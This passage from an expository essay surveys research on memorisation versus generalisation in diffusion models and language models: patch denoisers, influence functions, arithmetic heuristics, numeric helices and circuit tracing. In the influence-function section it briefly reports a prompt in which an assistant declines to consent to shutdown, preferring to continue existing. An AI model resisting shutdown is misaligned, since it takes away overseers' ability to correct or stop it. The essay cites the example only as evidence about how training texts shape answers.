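Each eₖ is a pattern of light and dark, and λₖ is how much of it the network keeps. A value near 1 keeps the pattern, and a value near 0 removes it as noise. The patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas. They varied with the input, so the network was not using a fixed set.

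Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested whether the network's design favours wave patterns that follow an image's contours. A network trained on artificial images with smooth regions and smooth outlines removed noise about as well as theory allows. Another was trained on images of discs that varied in only five ways. Five patterns would have been enough for these images, but the network used additional waves that made its results worse. Performance also fell substantially when the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroyed the contours. The network therefore did not store all kinds of image equally well.

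These results are strong evidence that the networks don't store whole images, but much weaker evidence that they don't store patches. Each of the large sets contained 100,000 faces of 80 × 80 pixels, and so 640 million patches. A small patch of cheek or hair in one set is very likely to have a close match in the other, even though no whole face does. Hunt and colleagues confirmed that patch matching can produce the same convergence. They built two patch denoisers from separate sets of images and trained two networks of each type on the same sets. All six produced very similar images from the same noise.

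*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an even simpler method, a linear denoiser, accounts for much of the agreement between networks trained on separate data. The denoiser uses only the average image and how pairs of pixels vary together. When the researchers split the data so that these statistics differed, the networks' images agreed much less. This agreement therefore shows that the networks rely on what their datasets have in common, which could be patches, features or simple statistics.

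The agreement between networks also has limits. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces gave different results when they started from images with little noise, so they had not learned the same fine detail. Many generation methods also add fresh noise at each step. According to *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026), the similarity between two networks' images approached 1 when they received the same added noise and stayed near 0 when they did not. The networks could still have learned the same function, since a function can give different outputs when the added noise differs.

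### The interval before memorisation

Even when a dataset is small enough for a network to memorise, the network may not do so straight away. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training image as from the second nearest.

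A network with 4 million weights began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. It began to memorise its training images after about 300 steps per image. With 1,000 images, it could therefore produce good new faces from about step 100,000 to about step 300,000. With 10,000 images, it could do so until about step 3 million. By the same arithmetic, this interval would disappear with fewer than about 330 images.

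Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay in memorisation grew in proportion to the size of the dataset even when they used every training image in every step. Training on each image less often therefore can't be the only reason that larger datasets delay memorisation.

In their explanation, the network learns the smooth part of the perfect solution first. Suppose there are two training images, each a single pixel, with values −1 and 1. At a noise strength of 0.1, the perfect estimate jumps from −0.76 to 0.76 as the input rises from −0.01 to 0.01. A larger dataset produces many such jumps between training images. Gradient descent tends to learn gradual changes before abrupt ones, so for a long time the network has learned only a smoothed version of the solution, which depends little on the particular training images.

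The order is reversed in modular addition, where the network memorised its training pairs long before it generalised. Generalising comes first here because the smooth solution is easier for the network to learn. Larger U-Nets reached both stages sooner, but the interval opened at about the same number of images. Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with 1 to 16 million weights, and mostly used plain gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, both stages still occurred on artificial data, but after far fewer steps.

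In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) found that a single diffusion model can copy isolated training images while producing new images where it has many similar training examples. Classes with more varied images were memorised more strongly because their examples were further apart.

### Is a patch an example or a feature?

A stored patch resembles a stored example in some ways. In the patch theory, it is an exact copy of part of a training image, and the denoiser uses it by measuring similarity, as the exemplar model does, without needing to learn features. The method in *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) generates variations on a single image by working directly with its patches, and its results are at least as good as those of earlier diffusion models trained for the task.

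In other ways, the patch is a feature. A piece of vertical edge can occur in a trouser leg, a sleeve or a shoe, and the denoiser can use it in any position and next to patches from other images. This compositional reuse has the same advantage as sharing subtemplates among stories. A patch can be both a stored example and a reusable feature, because what a system stores and which units it can recombine are separate questions.

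A trained network may not store patches at all. Kamb and Ganguli's residual network has roughly 3.5 million weights of 32 bits each, which hold at most 113 million bits in total. The 50,000 small photographs it trained on take up about 1.2 billion bits. Photographs can be compressed, but usually not by a factor of ten without losing detail, so the weights can't contain an exact copy of every patch. The network must use some shorter description that gives nearly the same outputs. A formula that refers to stored examples can predict the behaviour of a system that stores none, as with Ashby and Rosedahl's model of the brain.

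The success of simpler predictors strengthens this doubt. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues on the Wiener filter, the best linear method of removing noise. The filter calculates each pixel as a weighted sum of noisy pixels, with weights that depend only on how pixel values vary together across the training set. It stores no patches, yet it predicted trained networks better than recent theories based on the perfect denoiser. Using the filter to set the shape and size of the patches gave the most accurate theory so far.

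The filter also showed that locality can come from the data. It used nearby pixels for ordinary photographs but distant ones for faces photographed in the same alignment, and trained networks did the same. Imperceptible changes to the training images altered which pixels a network used. Even if a network matches patches, training determines which surrounding pixels matter, much as attention weights determine which properties matter in the exemplar model.

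Feldman's test for memorisation, which compares networks trained with and without an item, could show whether a patch acts as an example or a feature. If leaving out the patch hardly changes the generated images, the network has learned something better described as a feature that many patches share. If a detail disappears, the network was relying on that one example. Networks trained on separate faces converge, which suggests that they mostly use shared features, while Merger and Goldt's isolated images show that the same network can also depend on single examples.

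The parts that a network recombines need not be patches of pixels. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) proves that for data with a certain compositional structure, the perfect denoiser can calculate each part from a limited set of pixels and a limited portion of the description it receives. The proof extends to learned representations, where a part could be a property such as style instead of an area of the image. A network would have to learn to separate such parts before it could compare them with anything it had stored.

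## What has been found inside language models

Feldman and Zhang identified memorised images by training thousands of classifiers on different parts of the data. Training that many large language models would take too much computation, so researchers instead estimate which training texts affected an answer, trace the calculation that produced it, or change a familiar problem and check whether the model can still solve it.

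### Tracing an answer to its training texts

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a particular text. For a text z and an output f, such as the logarithm of an answer's probability, the formula is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

L(z) is the loss on the text, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. H is a table of how the total training loss curves as the weights change. Where the loss curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the other texts, so adding one text changes the weights only a little. Dividing the result by the number of training texts gives the expected change in the output.

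The simplest case is a model that learns a single number, the average of its training values. Suppose 100 values average 10 and someone adds a 20. The influence function predicts that the average will rise by (20 − 10) / 100 = 0.1. The true increase is 0.099.

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models of this size by treating the layers as independent and approximating H for each one. Leaving out H would reduce the formula to a dot product of gradients, like Domingos's tangent kernel at the end of training. When Grosse and colleagues tried this on a smaller language model, the texts with the highest scores had no noticeable connection to the question, unlike the texts they found using H.

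If a model answers by recalling a few stored texts, those texts should have most of the influence on the answer, whereas if it uses features learned from many texts, the influence should be widely spread. Grosse and colleagues found that the influence was spread widely but unevenly. On their scale, a text with an influence of 1 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. In the largest model, values above 0.1 were rare, and for the eight prompts they plotted, no text reached 1. In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1 per cent of texts had between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, though that 1 per cent was still 50,000 texts out of 5 million.

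The method can detect memorisation. For six prompts based on famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the most influential texts contained those passages. Apart from such cases, Grosse and colleagues found no clear example where the AI assistant they studied copied a whole sentence.

Larger models also relied on texts that resembled the prompt in more abstract ways. One prompt was a school arithmetic problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million weights, a highly influential text came from a lawsuit about the clips that secure a lift. For the model with 52 billion, the two most influential texts were the solution to a trigonometry problem and a passage that works out the average number of friends in a group. When two prompts were translated into Korean and Turkish, English texts had almost no influence in the smallest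 model, but their influence grew with model size. In the larger models, similarity evidently depended less on shared words.

Even the largest model remained sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various training sentences would help the model complete it. Rewordings that kept the name at the end helped, but sentences that began with the name helped much less, whether or not they included the rest of the fact. Similarly, reversing the order of the languages in one text reduced its influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation from 0.116 to 0.030. These results count against the idea that a model stores each fact as a relation it can use in either direction.

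The same evidence can support different conclusions. In one of the prompts, a user asks an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. The most influential text for the largest model was a scene with the computer Hal from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. Shalizi (2026) uses this example in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* to argue that generative AI is "information retrieval and synthesis". The reply resembles a familiar kind of story, but it shares few words with the scene. Another highly influential text describes a man close to death in a desert. The common element in the texts is a wish to go on living, which is a feature in the sense used here. Synthesis requires some way of combining such features.

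Influence functions often match the results of retraining poorly, as Grosse and colleagues point out. They describe small changes around the finished weights, so they probably miss major reorganisations during training, such as the change from memorisation to trigonometry in Nanda and colleagues' network. Grosse and colleagues also calculated influence only for the feed-forward layers and a fraction of the training text. The assistant that wrote many of the answers was larger than any of the models they examined.

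### Documents behind facts and calculations

A model might retrieve facts but calculate the answers to mathematical problems. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare the two tasks in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical problems that it could solve reliably. The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

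One of the problems was (7 − 4) × 7. A model that retrieves solved problems should depend on documents that contain this calculation, or at least the steps 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21, whereas a model that has learned a procedure should depend on documents that show how to do such calculations, whatever numbers they use.

| | Factual questions | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer among the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | 55% | 7.4% |
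| Answer among the 500 most influential documents, larger model | 30% | 0% |
| A document's influence on different questions | Mostly unrelated | Often similar for problems of the same type |
| Typical influence of a single document | Higher | Lower |
| Main sources | Wikipedia and trivia | Mathematics, code, StackExchange and ArXiv |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, Ruis and colleagues found documents that contained the answer to a step, but these documents were not among the 500 most influential.

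The clearest case was finding the slope of a line through two points, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Documents that gave this method as a formula or as code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. To check whether the problems' similar wording explained the pattern, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning. A document's influence on one control question mostly did not predict its influence on another, though the layout of the worked solutions explained part of the similarity between the real problems.

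This is good evidence against the version of the retrieval account in which a model stores whole solved problems. It fits Chollet's programs with open slots much better, since the slope formula is such a program, and it also fits the feature account. But the documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with other types of problem, so the study does not show that the models could combine procedures in new ways.

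In the larger model, the most influential documents had a somewhat greater share of the total influence for mathematical problems than for facts. This was unexpected, because a general method might seem to depend on a wider range of documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to encounter a fact many times to memorise it, but they also say the result could be noise. For the problem with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the question.

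The documents were also only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the models could have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the influential documents they found were relevant and because simple subtraction and multiplication are not rare. They also tested the method by removing influential documents from the data used to fine-tune a model (train it further on particular tasks). The model's accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

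### Narrow rules for arithmetic

Researchers can know that a document about slopes affected an answer without knowing what the model learned from it. To find out, they examine the calculation inside the model. A common method is activation patching, in which they might run a model on "226 − 68 =" but replace one component's output with its output for "21 + 17 =". If the answer changes, the component probably matters for the calculation.

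Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied this method to four language models with between 6 and 70 billion weights. A few attention heads, which are the separate units of an attention layer, copy information about the two numbers to the last position in the text. The middle and later feed-forward layers then produce the answer. In the model they studied most closely, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 200 hidden units in each of these layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of its performance.

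Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with units that follow narrow rules, which they call heuristics. One unit becomes active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. The researchers did not find units that respond to particular problems, which a model would need if it stored solved problems. Nor did they find the method taught in schools, which is to add or subtract one column at a time and carry digits.

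Several rules can together give the answer to 226 − 68, even if none of them gives it alone. Suppose one rule raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the largest total increase. Each rule adds only a little to the scores, so a model can still give the right answer if one of them fails.

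Nikankin and colleagues tested this explanation by switching off units. Switching off all the units for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems where that type applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. In another test, switching off units for the rules that should apply to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units for unrelated rules.

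The model's mistakes came from weak support for the correct answer rather than a lack of rules. On average, more units were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together these units raised the score of the correct answer slightly less, a shortfall that a complete algorithm would not have.

These rules are closer to features than to stored examples. Nearly 26,000 subtractions between numbers up to 1,000 have an answer between 150 and 180, and the same unit can contribute to all of them. But Nikankin and colleagues also describe the rules as memorised, because each unit links a pattern in the input to a fixed set of likely answers, as in Geva and colleagues' key-value memories. The models therefore reuse memorised pieces that are much smaller than a solved problem.

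The rules also developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. Switching off the relevant rules sharply reduced accuracy even in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. They found no sign that the model had first used a different method, whereas Nanda and colleagues' small network memorised answers before it learned to calculate them. But the earliest version of Pythia in the study had already been trained for 23,000 steps, so a brief period of memorisation could have ended before then.

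The study has two other limitations. The researchers chose the types of rule they looked for, so they may have missed patterns that people don't find natural. The models treated numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and a model that receives each digit separately might calculate differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same kind of calculation. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia and a version of Llama add numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia.

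They began with how the models represent a single number. Part of the representation changes steadily as the number grows, like a position along a line. Other parts repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, like positions on circles. On the circle with a period of 10, for example, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 all occupy the same point. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. For a number a, they write it as

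h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each period T, and a table C of fitted numbers that places them in the model's representation.

Adding two numbers means adding their positions on each circle, as Nanda and colleagues' network did for modular addition. The positions for 47 + 28 = 75 are as follows.

| Period of circle | Position of 47 | Position of 28 | Position of the sum |
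|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 100 | 47 | 28 | 75 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with a period of 100, so a little noise could turn 75 into 76. On the circle with a period of 10, they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. Sums such as 43 and 143 have the same position on all four circles, so the model needs the line to distinguish them.

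To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a different first number, then replaced its representation of that number with the helix fit for the original number. They measured how much this raised the score of the original problem's correct answer. The model's own representation of the original number raised the score by up to 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

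They then traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the important middle step of this procedure, in which the model combines the two numbers. They suspect that it uses identities such as the cosine rule in Nanda and colleagues' network. They also accept that the procedure may be only one of several methods a model uses together. The helix of the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size on three other tasks, including multiplying a number by 1.5.

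The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A unit that reads the circle with a period of 10 may be active whenever the answer ends in a particular digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. A unit that reads the line can respond to a range of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to individual units as combinations of a line and waves with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with this description, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. The heuristics may therefore be the steps by which a model reads and changes the helix, along with some that the helix does not explain.

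The remaining disagreement is whether these steps amount to an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think they do, because the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues consider the waves only one part of a larger collection of rules. GPT-J's accuracy of 80.5 per cent on these simple additions is consistent with both accounts, since a patchy collection of rules and an algorithm that works with noisy representations would both make mistakes.

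Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores solved problems. The answers to all 10,000 additions of this kind amount to about 76,000 bits. GPT-J's 6 billion weights could hold more than 20 billion bits at the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured, about 3.6 bits per weight. The model therefore had room to memorise every answer, but it mostly relied on units and representations that many problems share.

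### Digit lookup and two-step recall

Studies of arithmetic in open models don't show whether commercial models work similarly. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's feed-forward layers with a component that is easier to interpret. This replacement has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers traced how the active features affected one another and the answer, then tested their explanation by changing those features in the original model.

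In addition problems, the model uses features that work like entries in a table of digit sums. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Since 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 both fit this pattern but have different sums, the model also needs an estimate of the sum's size, which a separate part of the calculation supplies. If the estimate is in the nineties, for example, the only answer that fits is 95.

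Computing the last digit and the size separately fits both earlier explanations. The feature for 6 and 9 is a narrow rule of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues found, and the last digit and the size correspond to a circle and the line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. The calculation also combines retrieval and reuse. The model retrieves the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and it can reuse that fact in any addition with those last digits. A full table of last digits has 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

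Models can handle facts in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". A model that had memorised a similar sentence could go directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". A model that combined separate facts would first have to identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for capitals, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the features for Texas with features for California taken from a question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the question still mentioned Dallas.

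The swap is strong evidence that the model can apply its knowledge of state capitals to an intermediate result from elsewhere. Such reuse saves storage, as VanLehn's shared subtemplates do, because the model can store each state's capital once instead of once for every city in that state.

But the model also used a shortcut that connected Dallas and the request for a capital to Austin more directly. It used both methods together, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. A shortcut may be more likely for a famous pair such as Dallas and Austin, whose names often occur together in text, than for a small town and its state capital.

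Other swaps suggest that the model can recombine more than facts about places. According to the review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers could change the operation from finding an opposite to finding a synonym, the word it applied to from "small" to "hot", or the language of the answer. Each change worked separately, as one would expect if the model represents these parts independently.

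These examples show that such mechanisms exist in a large commercial model, but not how often the model uses them. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their examples from these successes, and even then their explanations cover only a small part of the calculation. If the method works best when a calculation has a few clear features, it will make the model look more orderly than it is. The method also takes the model's pattern of attention as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects which parts of the text to combine.

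### Changing familiar problems

Researchers can test a model by taking a problem that may have been in its training data and changing the names, the numbers or a rule. These tests need no access to the model's weights, so outsiders can apply them to any model. The table uses the problem about Natalia's 72 clips to show what different versions of the two accounts predict. In the last row, the new rule is that each clip sold in May counts double.

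| Change | Correct answer | Recall of the whole problem | Template with open slots | Recombination of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different names and objects | 72 | 72, if the model still recognises the problem | 72 | 72 |
| 60 friends instead of 48 | 90 | 72 | 90 | 90 |
| Clips sold in May count double | 96 | 72 | 72 | 96 |

A model that gives the old answer after the numbers in a problem change has probably recalled the whole problem. ChatGPT made this kind of mistake in its answer about steel and feathers. Changing the numbers can't distinguish a template from recombination, so the best evidence comes from changing the rules. Even then, a model could already have a template for the new rules.

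Some failures don't fit any column of the table. For example, GPT-3 could add up items of stationery but not animals, although changing the objects should make no difference to any method that works for numbers in general.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) was an early attempt to study the limits of mathematical reasoning in language models by altering problems. Ruis and colleagues cite several other studies, from 2022 to 2024, that found models' reasoning to be brittle. A common finding was that success depended on how often similar problems occurred in the training data. Supporters of either account would expect this, because a network also needs enough examples to learn a general method. Henighan and colleagues' toy networks, for instance, learned features only from large datasets.

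A fall in accuracy is especially hard to interpret when new numbers make the arithmetic harder. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested were worse at adding larger numbers. If a model gets each addition right 80.5 per cent of the time, as GPT-J did on average, it will get all four additions in a problem right only about 42 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. For Llama, which got 98 per cent of additions right, the figure is 92 per cent. A model could choose the correct method every time and still do worse on the altered problems. Researchers can check for this by giving the model a calculator, or by seeing whether its wrong answers match the answer to the original problem or contain slips in the new calculation.

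Good results can also be misleading. Ruis and colleagues point out that benchmark problems often appear in training data and that even rephrased copies can affect a model's score. Once researchers publish altered problems, developers may train later models on those too. A fair test of a current model therefore needs changes its developers could not have anticipated.

The early results are also weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which can write out long calculations and check them. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on the games in ARC-AGI-3 make it unlikely that such models can only repeat familiar solutions. But these games aren't altered versions of familiar ones, so the scores don't show how much a model's accuracy changes when someone alters a problem it knows.
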